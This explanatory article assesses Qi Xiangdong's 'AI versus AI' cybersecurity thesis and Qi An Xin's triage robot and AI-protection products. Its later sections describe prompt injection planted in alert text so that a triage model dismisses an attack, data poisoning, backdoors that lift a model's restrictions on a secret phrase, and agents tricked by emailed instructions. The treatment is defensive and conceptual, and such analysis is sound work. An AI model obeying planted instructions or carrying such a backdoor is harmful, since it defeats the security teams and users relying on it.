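# Qi Xiangdong's "AI versus AI" defence thesis and Qi An Xin's AI security products

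## Who is Qi Xiangdong, and why does he say AI attacks need AI defence?

Qi Xiangdong is a Chinese entrepreneur and the chairman of Qi An Xin, a large cybersecurity company that sells mainly to businesses and government bodies. He previously co-founded the internet security firm Qihoo 360 with Zhou Hongyi. He also sits on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government and meets every March. Since 2024 he has argued that organisations can withstand attacks made with artificial intelligence (AI) only if they also use AI defences, which his company sells. The short form of this claim is "AI versus AI" or, closer to the Chinese, "use AI to counter AI".

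Most of Qi's statements on the subject date from March, when members of the advisory body put proposals to the government, or June, when he speaks at the Beijing Cybersecurity Conference. He chairs the conference, and many of his customers attend. He therefore tends to present the same idea first as a policy request and later as a sales argument.

### How a security operations centre handles alerts

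A large organisation runs many security products, such as firewalls at the edge of the network, software that looks for malicious programs on staff computers, and sensors that monitor the traffic in between. Each raises an alert when it detects a possible attack. The alerts go to a security operations centre, the team and software that monitor the network. Someone there triages each alert by checking which machine it concerns and what happened just before and after, then deciding whether to dismiss it or treat it as real. A real attack then needs a response, such as cutting the machine off from the network.

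Triage can mistake a harmless event for an attack (a false alarm) or a real attack for a harmless event (a miss), and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. In a June 2024 keynote, printed in full in the company's in-house magazine (Qi An Xin, 2024), Qi said that most companies had long preferred to avoid false alarms, because attacks were rare and blocking a legitimate transaction hurt the business immediately. Now that professional and state-backed groups do much of the attacking, he wants companies to aim for zero misses. But a system that flags everything suspicious produces far more alerts than anyone can read.

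One of Qi's customers, a firm with more than 10,000 employees, had over 100,000 alerts a day and 12 people to deal with them. They got through about 6,000 a day, or 6 per cent. Each person handled 500, roughly one a minute over an eight-hour shift. At that rate, reading every alert would take about 200 people. Qi had earlier put one expert's output at 120,000 alerts a year, which is nearly the same pace, in Global Times' *China to accelerate integration of cybersecurity and AI to deal with risks* (2024). He also cited a company survey of firms of this size. In 86 per cent of them, fewer than ten people ran security operations, and they triaged under 5 per cent of the alerts. Only 1 per cent had more than 30 such staff, and even they reached just 10 per cent. He did not say how many firms the company had surveyed.

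Qi also said in the speech that Qi An Xin's service staff had handled 2,959 emergencies. In every company that attackers had got into, he said, the security equipment had raised an alert about the threat and nobody had followed it up. He calls these cases misses, even though the equipment had detected the threat. The finding is weaker than it sounds, because if a network produces 100,000 alerts a day, an investigator who looks back after a break-in will nearly always find one that pointed to it. It is much harder to know whether an analyst reading that alert on the day would have recognised the threat in time.

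### How the thesis changed between 2024 and 2026

Qi set out the thesis in March 2024, in a group interview before the advisory body's annual session. Global Times reported that he saw three kinds of risk. First, AI worsens existing threats such as fraud and data leaks, because it can quickly write phishing emails and malicious code or fake a face and a voice. Second, it increases attackers' advantage over defenders, because people who cannot program can now attack and skilled groups can improve their tools. Third, it makes weapons more autonomous. Only the second risk has much to do with how a company should defend its network. His answer was "intelligence against intelligence", together with "coordinated development between humans and machines", so the thesis included a role for people from the start.

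Three months later he went further, telling the conference that whoever had AI would win the contest between attack and defence, and that security would cease to exist without it. He claimed a specific gain for each stage of defence. AI that reads every alert from a single product would cut misses by 90 per cent, a tenfold gain. Linking the products together would let only one threat in a thousand through, a hundredfold gain. Tracing an attack would take minutes or seconds instead of a day, which he counted as a thousandfold gain. He gave these round numbers in a speech and cited no trial that had produced them.

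The more useful part of the keynote was a warning that installing a large model is not enough. Qi named three conditions:

- **Good data.** The model needs training data that cover many kinds of attack, and fresh material from real incidents.
- **Systematic security.** An organisation's security products have to work together and connect to its business systems, so that a verdict leads to action.
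- **Common standards.** Products from different makers often cannot read one another's data, so the industry needs a shared format for what goes into the AI system and a shared set of commands for what comes out.

These conditions are sensible, but they also describe a large vendor. Qi said that his company held more security data than anyone else in the country. In the same issue of the company magazine, its editor, Li Jianping, advised readers to work with large security firms because small ones would struggle. Others at the company were more careful than Qi, its chairman. Its president, Wu Yunkun, said that network security has no silver bullet and that AI is not one either. Han Yonggang, a vice-president, told an energy forum that AI could not yet replace existing security teams and mostly assisted them.

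In 2025 Qi described the threat in darker terms. *AI development calls for 'AI+ security'* (Global Times, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI had made "saturation" attacks possible. In *AI advance prompting security safeguards* (Ouyang, 2025), he said AI-powered attacks could come on a scale that made traditional defences obsolete. His remedy, however, became more mundane, and his June keynote that year dealt largely with how badly security products fit together. *Exploring Pathways for Cybersecurity Industry in AI Era* (Li, 2025) reports him saying that more than 90 per cent of large government bodies and companies bought their equipment from over ten vendors and ended up with a patchwork. He wanted a "lead security system architect" to coordinate the suppliers.

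By March 2026, "use AI to counter AI" had become one of several measures Qi recommended. In an interview with Lu (2026), *为AI预设"安全护栏"非常有必要* (roughly, "AI very much needs safety guardrails built in beforehand"), he listed it after building security into every stage of an AI application's life and setting clear legal limits. The interview was about the safety of AI products, so the order may reflect the topic more than a change in his views.

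The June 2026 speech is harder to explain by the occasion. Qi again opened with an imbalance between attack and defence, according to Huanqiu's *BCS 2026* (2026). But he now said defenders could not realistically correct it by getting better at finding vulnerabilities or by relying on the security built into AI itself. He concluded that network security as a whole had to be upgraded. The two rejected options appear in a news flash, GMT8 Press' *Qi Xiangdong* (2026), which wrongly calls Qi the chairman of Qihoo 360, so its exact wording may be unreliable. The conclusion is secure, since *AI Era Unleashes New Cybersecurity Imperatives* (Li, 2026) quotes him calling an integrated, layered system "the inevitable path". In two years his emphasis had moved from AI as the deciding factor to a well-built system in which AI is one component, a more defensible but less distinctive position.

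### What the argument establishes

Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. AI makes attacks cheaper, so there will be more of them and they will move faster.
2. More attacks mean more alerts, while the number of people who can read alerts grows slowly.
3. A growing share of alerts will therefore go unread unless machines read them.
4. So defence against AI attacks has to use AI.

The evidence for the first step is good. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency that advises British organisations on digital defence, judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups. On 24 November 2026, it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers were combining freely available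 hacking software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

In a March 2024 report on malicious uses of AI, Qi An Xin (2024) described the fully automated attack systems of the day as mostly proofs of concept, unstable in real networks. It expected truly usable ones, built on AI agents, within one to two years, or by March 2026 at the latest. AI agents are systems that carry out a task in many steps with little or no human direction. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which its model Claude had done most of the hacking, with people stepping in at a few decision points. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown flaws across all major operating systems and browsers and could write code to exploit them on its own, as Tencent's *Discovering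 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) recounts. By November organisations in several sectors were reporting attacks by AI agents to the NCSC. Security companies have every reason to predict danger, but this forecast was about right. It was perhaps a few months too early if "fully automated" means that no human takes part at all and "usable" means within reach of ordinary criminals.

The second step is mostly arithmetic. Twelve analysts who each read 500 alerts a day cover 6 per cent of 100,000 daily alerts. If the alerts double, the same team covers 3 per cent, and it needs twelve more analysts to get back to 6 per cent. No organisation can hire analysts as fast as an attacker can start more copies of a program. The weak spot is the assumption that alerts rise in proportion to attacks. Many alerts come from harmless activity and badly tuned products, and a team can remove a good part of those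 without AI.

The last step does not fully follow from the third. If people cannot read the alerts, some machine has to, but it need not be a large language model. Security teams have used fixed rules, scripts and older forms of machine learning for years. Qi's best answer is that triage takes judgement, because a login at three in the morning may come from a thief or an administrator, and a fixed rule cannot weigh the context. This is plausible, but only measuring performance can settle it, and the record of earlier attempts is a reason to ask for the measurements. In early 2024 the research firm Gartner noted in *预测2024:人工智能与网络安全* (2024), a forecast on AI and network security, that past efforts to fully automate complex security work had rarely succeeded. Models have improved enormously since then, so that record does not show how well current products work.

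Even good AI triage may not be a sufficient defence, because an attack that sets off no alert never reaches the model. An alert correctly judged still has to lead to a response before the attacker has finished, which is why Qi insists on connected products. And if AI makes attackers and defenders each ten times as productive, the old imbalance between them remains. Qi's argument shows that defenders who refuse to automate will fall behind, but it doesn't establish how well those who do automate will fare.

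### Would ordinary good practice do instead?

The NCSC statement that supports the first step of Qi's argument also contains the most awkward evidence against his conclusion. The AI-assisted attacks it described exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave the attackers nothing that a typical criminal could not already get. In Martin's summary, the agency's message is that AI has not made established security practice obsolete, but leaves less room for error to organisations that neglect the basics. These include installing updates promptly, protecting accounts with more than a password and keeping systems off the public internet unless they need to be there. If attackers with AI still get in through familiar weaknesses, much of the defence against them does not require AI.

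Qi An Xin's own staff have supplied similar evidence. The company runs mock attacks for customers, and the June 2024 magazine describes one against an organisation in the transport sector. The attackers got in through a previously unknown flaw in the organisation's office software. After the defenders noticed and shut them out, the attackers got back in through another unknown flaw in the public website. From there they spread mainly because many internal servers shared the same administrator password and others had weak ones. No patch existed for either flaw, so updating would not have kept the attackers out. Using a different password on each server would have slowed them considerably without any need for AI.

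Qi could fairly reply that most organisations do not follow good practice, and that telling them to has not worked. He nearly makes this point himself when he complains, as Huanqiu reported, that Chinese institutions stop at complying with the rules and have little ability to withstand a real attack. In Britain, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) similarly blames "tech on the cheap" for old weaknesses that AI can now uncover, and calls for urgent investment.

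Qi could add that the agency was describing past attacks, and that attackers are improving quickly. One week later, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the leading models changes the calculation of risk for every organisation. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install security updates within hours. Few large organisations can update thousands of machines that quickly by hand, so Qi is right that good practice increasingly needs automation. But this automation removes weaknesses before an attack, and the NCSC's advice gives much less support to his case for automating the sorting of alerts during one.

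### Who else argues this way, and where they differ

Qi did not invent the idea. Nikesh Arora, who runs the American security company Palo Alto Networks, talked about fighting AI with AI in 2023. By March 2024 his company was selling a platform that carries out routine security tasks before an analyst looks at the incident, as Qi An Xin noted in a survey of its competitors. Some buyers agree with Qi. At his own conference in June 2024, Wang Jiye of State Grid, the national electricity company, said the priority was to use AI to defend against AI attacks. Jiang Nan of the oil company Sinopec spoke of beating magic with magic. A year later, Zhao Zhiguo of the Internet Society of China told the same conference that AI "further deepens the asymmetry between attackers and defenders" (China Daily, 2025).

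The government's interest is much broader than network defence. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Such a system could consist largely of laws.

Qi disagrees most sharply with his former partner Zhou Hongyi, who still heads 360. Zhou also wants to set AI against AI, but 360 has invested in AI tools that search for vulnerabilities, an approach Qi called unrealistic as a way to restore the balance. Anthropic took a similar approach to Zhou's on a larger scale in April 2026, when it launched Project Glasswing with 45 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, alongside its announcement about Mythos. The hope is that defenders will find the flaws first and fix them.

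Qi has a point, though. Finding a flaw does not protect an organisation until someone writes a fix and the organisation installs it, and an attacker needs just one organisation that has not. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026) likewise warns that finding vulnerabilities faster does not automatically make an organisation safer. Qi's doubts about AI's built-in security are also reasonable if he means the safeguards that developers put into their models, because those in one company's model do not restrain an attacker who downloads another. Searching for vulnerabilities is still useful, and Qi seems to agree, since in 2024 he listed it among the tasks for which his company uses AI.

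### What Qi asks for, and what he sells

In March 2024 Qi proposed that the government support "AI + security" as it had supported electric cars. He wanted a special fund, with subsidised loans or research projects for companies that develop products combining the two, rewards for those that achieve breakthroughs first, and subsidies for customers. In 2025 he asked again for a special fund, and also for mandatory security rules for organisations that use large language models. Nearly all of these measures would bring Qi An Xin money or customers. When he made the 2025 proposals, its "security robot" for triage had been on general sale for about a year, and it also offered a product that controls how staff use language models.

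He has also called for larger security budgets. In March 2024 he told Global Times that security should take more than 10 per cent of IT spending, citing the experience of developed countries. He compared 16.4 per cent in US federal civilian agencies with around 3 per cent in China. In June 2026 he said the US share was above 15 per cent, while China's had been below 2 per cent for years, under a world average of 3.05 per cent.

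The comparison has problems. The American figure covers only government agencies, while Qi compares it with China as a whole, including businesses. His two figures for China also conflict, since the share cannot have been below 2 per cent for years and around 3 per cent in 2024. And if the world average is 3.05 per cent, American federal agencies are far from typical, and 10 per cent is well above common practice abroad. China may well spend too little on security, but these figures do not show how much more it should spend.

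Qi An Xin needs the business because it lost 1.287 billion yuan in 2025, the largest loss among 27 listed Chinese security companies, according to a tally by the trade outlet 数据猿 in *数据安全的“天”,塌了又塌?*. The company attributed the loss partly to customers' budget cuts and fierce price competition. GMT8 Press reported that Qi, in the June 2026 speech, called the AI revolution a great boon to the security industry and expected innovative leading vendors to gain the most.

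## How does the security robot work, and what do its performance figures mean?

Qi An Xin's security robot is software built on a large language model. The company calls it a "virtual security expert" and launched it in Beijing on 25 August 2023 under the name Q-GPT. The display maker BOE and the carmaker Geely signed up at the event, according to the company's September magazine (Qi An Xin, 2023). An upgraded version, QAX-GPT, went on sale to every industry on 20 March 2024. By 2025 the company was also selling AISOC, a platform for running a whole security operations centre. The robot plugs into AISOC, which a company report describes as having a large model at its core (Qi An Xin, 2026).

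The company had used other forms of AI for years. It first used deep learning in 2015, to identify types of network traffic, according to its 2023 sustainability report. A language model can also read mixed material, such as an alert, a login record and a report on a past attack, and explain its verdict in plain language.

### What happens to an alert

The robot depends on other equipment. *QAX-GPT Security Robot v1.0*, a listing on AWS Marketplace China (Amazon's shop for business software), offers a download that contains only the application and its interface. The model runs on a separate server with H20 chips, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The alerts come from other Qi An Xin products, such as AISOC or Tianyan, which monitors network traffic, so a customer needs some of those products to use the robot. This requirement fits Qi's argument that security products must work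 together, and it also helps the company sell more of them.

Suppose an administrator's account logs in to a payroll server at three in the morning and copies a large file, and a sensor raises an alert. The robot triages the alert by analysing it together with related records. In Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises fight AI hackers with robotic guardians* (2024), Qi said that 99 per cent of alerts need this kind of expert analysis to avoid disrupting the business.

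If the alert looks serious, the robot searches for connected alerts and traces the activity back to its origin. It can also message the administrator to ask whether they made the login, which a human analyst seldom has time to do for every odd login. However, an intruder who controls the administrator's account may also receive the message and answer yes. The check helps only if the message goes through a channel the intruder does not control, such as a phone.

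The robot then draws up repair tasks, which in this case might include changing the password and disconnecting the server from the network, and writes an incident report. Staff can follow the work on a dashboard and ask the model questions. According to the marketplace listing, several AI agents work together to carry out these steps.

In its user terms for the triage service, Qi An Xin describes the output as for reference only and tells customers to verify it. It also says that the output should not be a ground for acting or declining to act, and that customers bear the consequences of relying on it. Companies that sell generative AI routinely disclaim its mistakes, so these terms are not evidence that the robot makes many. But triage means deciding whether to act, and a customer who checked every verdict would lose most of the time saved. Most customers will probably check only the alerts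 that the robot flags, so they would miss any attack that it wrongly dismisses.

### How the company trained it

The company says its experts labelled examples for the model to learn from, then tested the model and corrected its errors. The model has more than 100 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Zhang Zhuo, a vice-president, told Xinhua that the model also learned from analyses, reports and articles about cybersecurity, and that the aim was to reproduce "expert experience".

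Training a model on one team's verdicts is sensible, but it complicates testing. If the same team also marks the model's answers, a high score may show only that the model has learned to reproduce the team's judgments, including its blind spots. A fair test needs cases where someone has independently established what happened. The parameter count can't replace such a test, because a model's size is a poor guide to how well it sorts alerts.

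### Where "60 times" comes from

The company's best-known claim is about speed. At the 2023 launch, it equated one robot with more than 60 security experts and put the benefit at about 20 million yuan. Six days later, the broker Huaan Securities wrote in a note on the company's half-year results, *毛利润同比扭亏，垂类模型推广顺利* (2023), that the robot might reach 16 times an expert's efficiency and could replace 70 experts. On 1 March 2024, Qi told Global Times that the robot made alert handling 70 times as efficient. When it went on general sale three weeks later, the company returned to "more than 60 times".

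The numbers fit together neatly. The arithmetic here is the author's own, although the broker did specify that its 70 experts assumed round-the-clock operation:

- The company's sustainability report gives a "preliminary" estimate that the robot triages 16 alerts a minute.
- Qi's expert handles 120,000 alerts a year. Over about 2,000 working hours, that is one a minute, so the robot is 16 times as fast.
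- A year has 8,760 hours, or 4.38 times as many as the expert works.
- 16 × 4.38 is about 70.

With a 40-hour week and no holidays, the calculation gives 67 experts, which may explain "more than 60". Either way, the robot is 16 times as fast as an expert while both are working, and the rest of the multiple comes from the robot also working nights and weekends. An employee quoted in Xinhua's *Across China* (2023) in effect counted those extra hours twice by likening the robot to a team of more than 60 experts "who can work around the clock".

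This speed is useful, but it measures only how many verdicts the robot gives, not how many are correct. One robot also would not clear the backlog that Qi describes. At 16 alerts a minute, it handles about 23,000 a day, so his customer with 100,000 would need five.

The multiple also stayed at about 60 after the company upgraded the product. It was more than 60 for the first version, more than 60 for the upgraded one in March 2024, and 60 that November. Either the upgrade made triage no faster, or the company kept quoting a figure it had calculated in 2023. The undated marketplace listing claims that efficiency has more than doubled since the previous version, but doesn't define efficiency.

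The 20 million yuan saving appears to be based on the salaries of 70 experts, at about 290,000 yuan a year each. Few customers could save that much, because even large firms mostly have small security teams, as Qi's survey found. Instead, the robot would do work that nobody was doing before. That work may be very valuable, but its value shouldn't be measured by salaries these customers never paid.

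Qi mentioned to Global Times that the robot could save experts 80 per cent of the time they spend watching screens, which may be a more realistic figure. If each alert takes a fifth of the time, the same team can cover five times as many, so his customer's 12 analysts would go from covering 6 per cent of their alerts to 30 per cent. That would be a large improvement, but far less than a seventyfold one, and Qi did not explain how the 80 per cent was measured either.

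Press reports have mistakenly given the robot a much lower price. Chen (2024), in *QAX-GPT Security Robot goes on sale for the whole industry*, reports the sale and then claims that a single device costing as little as 20,000 yuan can protect smaller firms against 99.99 per cent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. Both figures belong to another product, the Qi'an Tianhe appliance, and a robot that needs its own AI server could hardly cost so little.

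The multiple stayed at 60, but the level of expert in the comparison rose. In March 2024, Chen reported that the company rated the robot's judgement as close to that of an intermediate expert, and Qi repeated this to Xinhua in August. In November, China Daily reported him as saying that one robot did the work of 60 "top-tier" analysts. The phrase may be the newspaper's, since the article paraphrases him in English. The difference matters because 60 mid-level analysts can read a lot of alerts but may all miss one that a top analyst would have recognised.

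### How many mistakes it makes

The claims about errors matter more than the ones about speed. In Qi An Xin's March 2024 magazine, the editor, Li Jianping, wrote that the robot's false alarm rate was close to half that of a person, and its miss rate only 5 per cent of a person's. The second figure means that for every 100 attacks people miss, the robot would miss five, not that it misses 5 per cent of all attacks.

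Neither Li nor Chen, who reported the same ratios, gave the human error rates behind them, so nobody can work out how often the robot is wrong. The following example of what the ratios could mean is again the author's own arithmetic, and only the ratios come from the company. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 alerts are real attacks, and that people miss 20 per cent of the attacks and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless alerts.

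| | Attacks missed | False alarms | Flagged alerts that are real | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (assumed) | 20 | 990 | 80 of 1,070, about 1 in 13 | 89.9% |
| Robot (claimed ratios) | 1 | 495 | 99 of 594, or 1 in 6 | 95.0% |
| Dismissing every alert | 100 | 0 | None flagged | 99.0% |

On these assumptions, five out of six alerts that the robot flags are false alarms, because harmless alerts outnumber real attacks by 99 to one and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. The robot would still make the workload manageable. For the customer with 100,000 alerts a day, it would flag about 5,900, including nearly every real attack, and 12 analysts can read 6,000.

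Other assumptions give quite different results. If people wrongly flag only 1 per cent of harmless alerts, the robot raises about 50 false alarms, and two in three of the alerts it flags are real attacks. If people miss 60 per cent of attacks, the robot misses three attacks instead of one.

It is also unclear who the people in the comparison were. A system with a twentieth of their misses and half their false alarms would be far better than they were, yet the company rated it as only close to an intermediate expert. Both claims can be true if those people were beginners, or tired analysts handling one alert a minute.

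The company may instead have counted unread alerts as human misses, as Qi does when he describes break-ins. People who read only 6 per cent of alerts would then miss about 94 per cent of attacks, if attacks are spread evenly across the alerts. A robot that read every alert and misjudged one real attack in 21 would have a miss rate 5 per cent as high. Reading every alert would be a real advantage, but the ratio would be a poor measure of how accurately the robot judged them. Neither Li's editorial nor Chen's report specifies which comparison the company made.

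A convincing test would have to be large, because real attacks are rare. To be 95 per cent sure that the robot misses fewer than one attack in 100, a buyer would need to see it judge about 300 real attacks without missing any. If one alert in 100 is real, that means around 30,000 alerts, and someone would have to examine the dismissed ones to find any misses. Li and Chen gave no sample size. In September 2025 the company announced that its security model had topped CyberSec-Eval, a leaderboard covering 11 areas of security. The announcement gave rankings but no miss rate for alerts, and two of the rivals it named, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1, were old models by then.

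### Response time and the 95 per cent figures

Li also wrote that the robot cut the time spent on a single threat by 98 per cent and reduced average investigation and response time from hours to minutes. A 98 per cent cut turns one hour into 72 seconds. Software can easily search records and draft a report that fast, but getting permission to switch off a payroll server takes longer. The figure therefore depends on whether it covers the time to reach a verdict or to complete the repair, which Li did not specify. In March 2026 Qi told Lu that response times had fallen from days to minutes. The robot's response time was still given in minutes, as it had been two years earlier, but the baseline had changed from hours to days.

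In March 2024 the company expected the robot to eventually help most customers automate 95 per cent of their security operations. Chen's report gives no date for this target and does not specify the unit, which could be alerts, tasks or working hours. Automating 95 per cent of alerts might still leave people with most of the difficult work.

The other is a claim about present performance. Qi told Lu that triage accuracy on the company's "intelligent operations platform", presumably AISOC with the robot's model inside it, had passed 95 per cent. He did not specify a test set. If accuracy means the share of all verdicts that are correct, the figure reveals little. In the example above, the robot scores 95 per cent, but a program that dismisses every alert scores 99. If half the alerts in the company's test set were real attacks, dismissing everything would score only 50 per cent, and 95 would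 be a good result. Even then, the robot could be missing up to one attack in ten if all its errors were misses.

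## How does Qi An Xin protect large models and AI agents?

The security robot uses AI for defence, with a language model that reads alerts about attacks on a customer's network. Protecting an AI system from attack is a different job, and the best protection may be a password. This distinction is common in the Chinese industry, and the *Foundation Model Safety Research Report* (Alibaba Cloud and more than 30 partners, 2024) divides the subject the same way.

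Qi treats protecting AI and using AI for defence as one programme. The March 2024 issue of Qi An Xin's magazine argues that the new security problems AI brings also need AI to solve them. A year later Qi told Ouyang that models were becoming part of city management, industrial control systems and government services, where a successful attack could halt production or cut off a service. That is a good reason to protect models, but it doesn't show that the protection has to use AI.

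Attackers can also target the AI systems used for defence. Qi An Xin's security robot reads material that attackers partly write, such as the subject line of a phishing email or the name of a malicious file. An attacker could hide an instruction there telling the model to treat the alert as harmless. This is prompt injection, the use of text written to make a language model disregard its instructions and follow an attacker's. In its February 2025 magazine, Qi An Xin (2025) warned that the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek were poor at resisting such attacks. In the same issue, the company announced that it had built DeepSeek into its own security agent.

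### Large Model Guard

Large Model Guard, launched alongside the robot in August 2023, addresses the more everyday risks posed by what an organisation's own staff and systems send to language models. Qi An Xin said at the launch that the product finds security risks, controls who can use which model, limits data leaks, traces violations and analyses how the organisation uses models.

To control leaks, software of this kind has to read an employee's request before it reaches the model. It can run in the employee's browser, as a separate program on the computer, or at a gateway that carries all the organisation's internet traffic. Web traffic is encrypted, so a gateway can read a request only if the organisation has set up its computers to let the gateway decrypt it. The launch notice does not specify where Large Model Guard runs.

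Samsung's experience shows why a company might want such a product. In 2023, Samsung allowed engineers in its semiconductor division to use ChatGPT to fix code. According to Qi An Xin, three leaks came to light in less than a month, and the leaked material included a new program's source code and records of internal meetings about hardware.

Suppose an engineer pastes 200 lines of confidential code into a public chatbot and asks why the program crashes. A typical control would work like this:

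1. It recognises the destination as an outside language model, usually from a list of known addresses.
2. It checks whether this engineer may use that model. If not, it stops the request there.
3. It inspects the text. It can look for fixed patterns, such as passwords or the word "confidential", or compare the code with digital fingerprints of the company's own files. It can also ask a trained model whether the text looks like company code.
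4. It blocks the request, removes the sensitive part, warns the engineer or lets the request through. It also records who sent what, so that someone can investigate later.

Only the third step might need AI. If the engineer renames the variables, the fingerprint may no longer match, but a trained model may still recognise the code. That model may also block a harmless snippet from a public tutorial, so the company again has to balance misses against false alarms. None of these checks stops an engineer who photographs the screen and uploads the picture from a personal phone. If the control keeps the full text of blocked requests, its log will also need protection because it will contain the company's secrets.

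### Private models on open servers

An organisation can avoid sending its code to an outsider by running a model on its own servers. Many Chinese organisations tried this after DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within weeks, local governments, hospitals, financial institutions and more than 20 companies owned by the central government had connected to DeepSeek's models or installed them.

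Qi An Xin warned that many were doing so without basic protection. Hunter, its platform for mapping machines reachable over the internet, found 8,971 servers running Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own equipment. Of these, 6,449 were active, and 88.9 per cent of the active ones, or about 5,700, required no authentication. A stranger could use their computing power, steal data, interrupt the service or delete the model. Some people were already using automated scripts to find open DeepSeek servers, and took up so much computing power that some servers crashed.

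In the same issue the magazine's editor, Li Jianping, turned this into a claim that 88.9 per cent of privately deployed large models were exposed on the internet. The scan cannot show that, because Hunter detects only machines that are reachable from outside, so a model behind a company's firewall is not counted. Ollama is also just one of several programs for running models, and it is popular with hobbyists. Qi An Xin did not break the servers down by country or type of owner, so it is unclear how many belonged to the government bodies and companies it was warning.

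The scan does show that most people who put an Ollama server on the internet did not restrict access to it. Ollama has no built-in password check, and a standard installation accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so someone usually has to open it to the network. That person should then add a login or a firewall rule, neither of which requires AI.

Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many servers, had a similar problem. It accepts commands without authentication. Pei Zhiyong, a researcher at Qi An Xin's think tank, describes how attackers exploited this for seven months to break into thousands of servers, where they tampered with models and installed software to mine cryptocurrency. Ray's developer, Anyscale, denied that this was a flaw, saying it had designed Ray to run inside a protected network, but many customers evidently ran it outside one.

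A private network does not make a model safe. In a test at a large company, Qi An Xin's staff broke in through a previously unknown flaw in a system facing the internet. They then used another unknown flaw to take over the machine through which administrators log in. That gave them control of the software that manages the company's applications, and eventually of the model, without having to trick the model itself. Real attackers could then have read its data, changed its answers or used its computing power.

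Qi An Xin's advice fits the findings. The company tells customers to assess the model and everything connected to it, then add protection and access controls, and finally separate the model from the rest of the network. A security consultant would recommend most of these steps for any valuable database.

### Testing the model itself

A language model also has weaknesses that a database does not. In March 2024 Qi An Xin released a package meant to secure AI projects across industries. It included a security framework, products based on that framework, an assessment service and testing tools. The company's magazines explain several risks that such an assessment needs to cover, drawing partly on a list by OWASP, an international organisation that publishes software security guidance.

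One risk is prompt injection. To test for it, a tester sends the model a set of known attack prompts and counts how many succeed. The tester types some in directly and hides others in a document that the model has to summarise. The score depends heavily on the prompts. One article in the February 2025 issue cites the American company Cisco, whose researchers succeeded with every attack they tried on DeepSeek-R1. Elsewhere the issue reports that DeepSeek failed 86 per cent of injection tests. Both figures can be right if the testers used different prompts. A good score therefore shows only that the model resisted those particular attacks, and an attacker can write new ones. A second AI model can help by producing thousands of variations for the tester to try.

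Training-data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips false or harmful examples into the data a model learns from so that it later gives bad answers. Qi An Xin explained in November 2023 that an attacker can also do this by chatting with the model and giving it misleading feedback, if the developer trains on users' conversations. A tester can check where the data came from, examine samples and question the finished model. These checks can miss poisoning because no one can read all of a large model's training text, and a few bad examples may affect its answers only on one narrow subject.

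Qi An Xin's own example of poisoning is doubtful. In October 2023, harmful teaching material turned up in a large Chinese education company's AI product, and the company's market value then fell by 12 billion yuan. The education company said a third party had introduced the material, so the cause may have been careless content checking, which Qi An Xin also acknowledges as a possibility in its article.

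A backdoor is harder to find. The model refuses harmful requests until a prompt contains a secret phrase, then drops its restrictions. A tester who doesn't know the phrase could ask thousands of questions and see nothing wrong. Malicious code in a model's files is easier to find. In 2024 the security company JFrog found that more than 100 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, could run an attacker's code on the computer of anyone who loaded them. Like antivirus software, a scanner can check a file for such code before anyone opens it.

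Attackers also disguise malicious software as tools for using a popular model. On 29 January 2025, a Qi An Xin monitoring system found two such packages, deepseeek and deepseekai, in Python's main public code library. The company warned that they sent the attacker details of the user's computer, possibly including access keys, although the code it published collects only a user ID, the machine's name and one setting. Qi An Xin judged that the attack could not work as set up and was probably a trial run. A search for similar names found nine packages, of which only these two were malicious. One of the others was DeepSpeed, a well-known Microsoft tool. Name matching can therefore narrow the search, but a person or program still has to examine the code.

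Excessive permissions are among the easiest risks to test. In an example from the February 2025 magazine, an employee asks the company's internal model what a colleague earns, and the model finds the salary in the personnel database and reveals it. A tester can find this fault by logging in as employees of different ranks and asking for information those employees should not see. The usual remedy is to limit the model's database searches to the access rights of the person asking.

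### AI agents and robots with bodies

Permissions matter even more for AI agents, because an agent can act on a bad instruction. If an agent can read email and send files, an attacker might be able to steal files just by emailing it instructions. In March 2026 Qi told Lu that over the previous two years the company had built defences for agents, large models and "embodied intelligence" (AI that controls a physical machine).

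Qi described three levels at which someone could attack such a machine. At the decision level, poisoned data or the model's own errors could make a warehouse robot, for example, misjudge what to do. At the execution level, an attacker could send it commands through a flaw in its software or in the cloud service it depends on. At the physical level, someone nearby could hijack its radio signal or install a program on it.

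Qi An Xin has been developing a defence for these machines that covers the device, the network, the cloud service and the robot itself. It also sells penetration testing, in which its staff look for ways in, work out attack scenarios and check whether known flaws in the robot's software can be exploited. Checking known flaws is a sensible start, but it will not find new ones. Qi spoke of having "explored" the integrated defence, which suggests it is at an early stage, and he gave no detection rate for it.

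An attack on a robot is also harder to respond to than one on a server. A security team can disconnect a compromised server and deal with the inconvenience later, but a robot that loses its connection while carrying a heavy load near people has to stop safely by itself. Its manufacturer therefore has to build part of the protection into the machine.

### How much of this protection uses AI?

The table sorts the main protections by how they usually work. Qi An Xin's own versions may differ in detail.

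| Protection | What it prevents | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Logins and firewalls for model servers | Strangers using or deleting a model | No |
| Rules on who may use which model | Staff using unapproved chatbots | No |
| Inspection of what staff send | Leaks of confidential material | Partly: AI can recognise reworded secrets |
| Scanning of model files | Malicious code running when a model loads | No |
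| Prompt injection tests | Attackers overriding the model's instructions | Partly: AI can write new attacks |
| Limits on what an agent can reach | A deceived agent doing serious damage | No |

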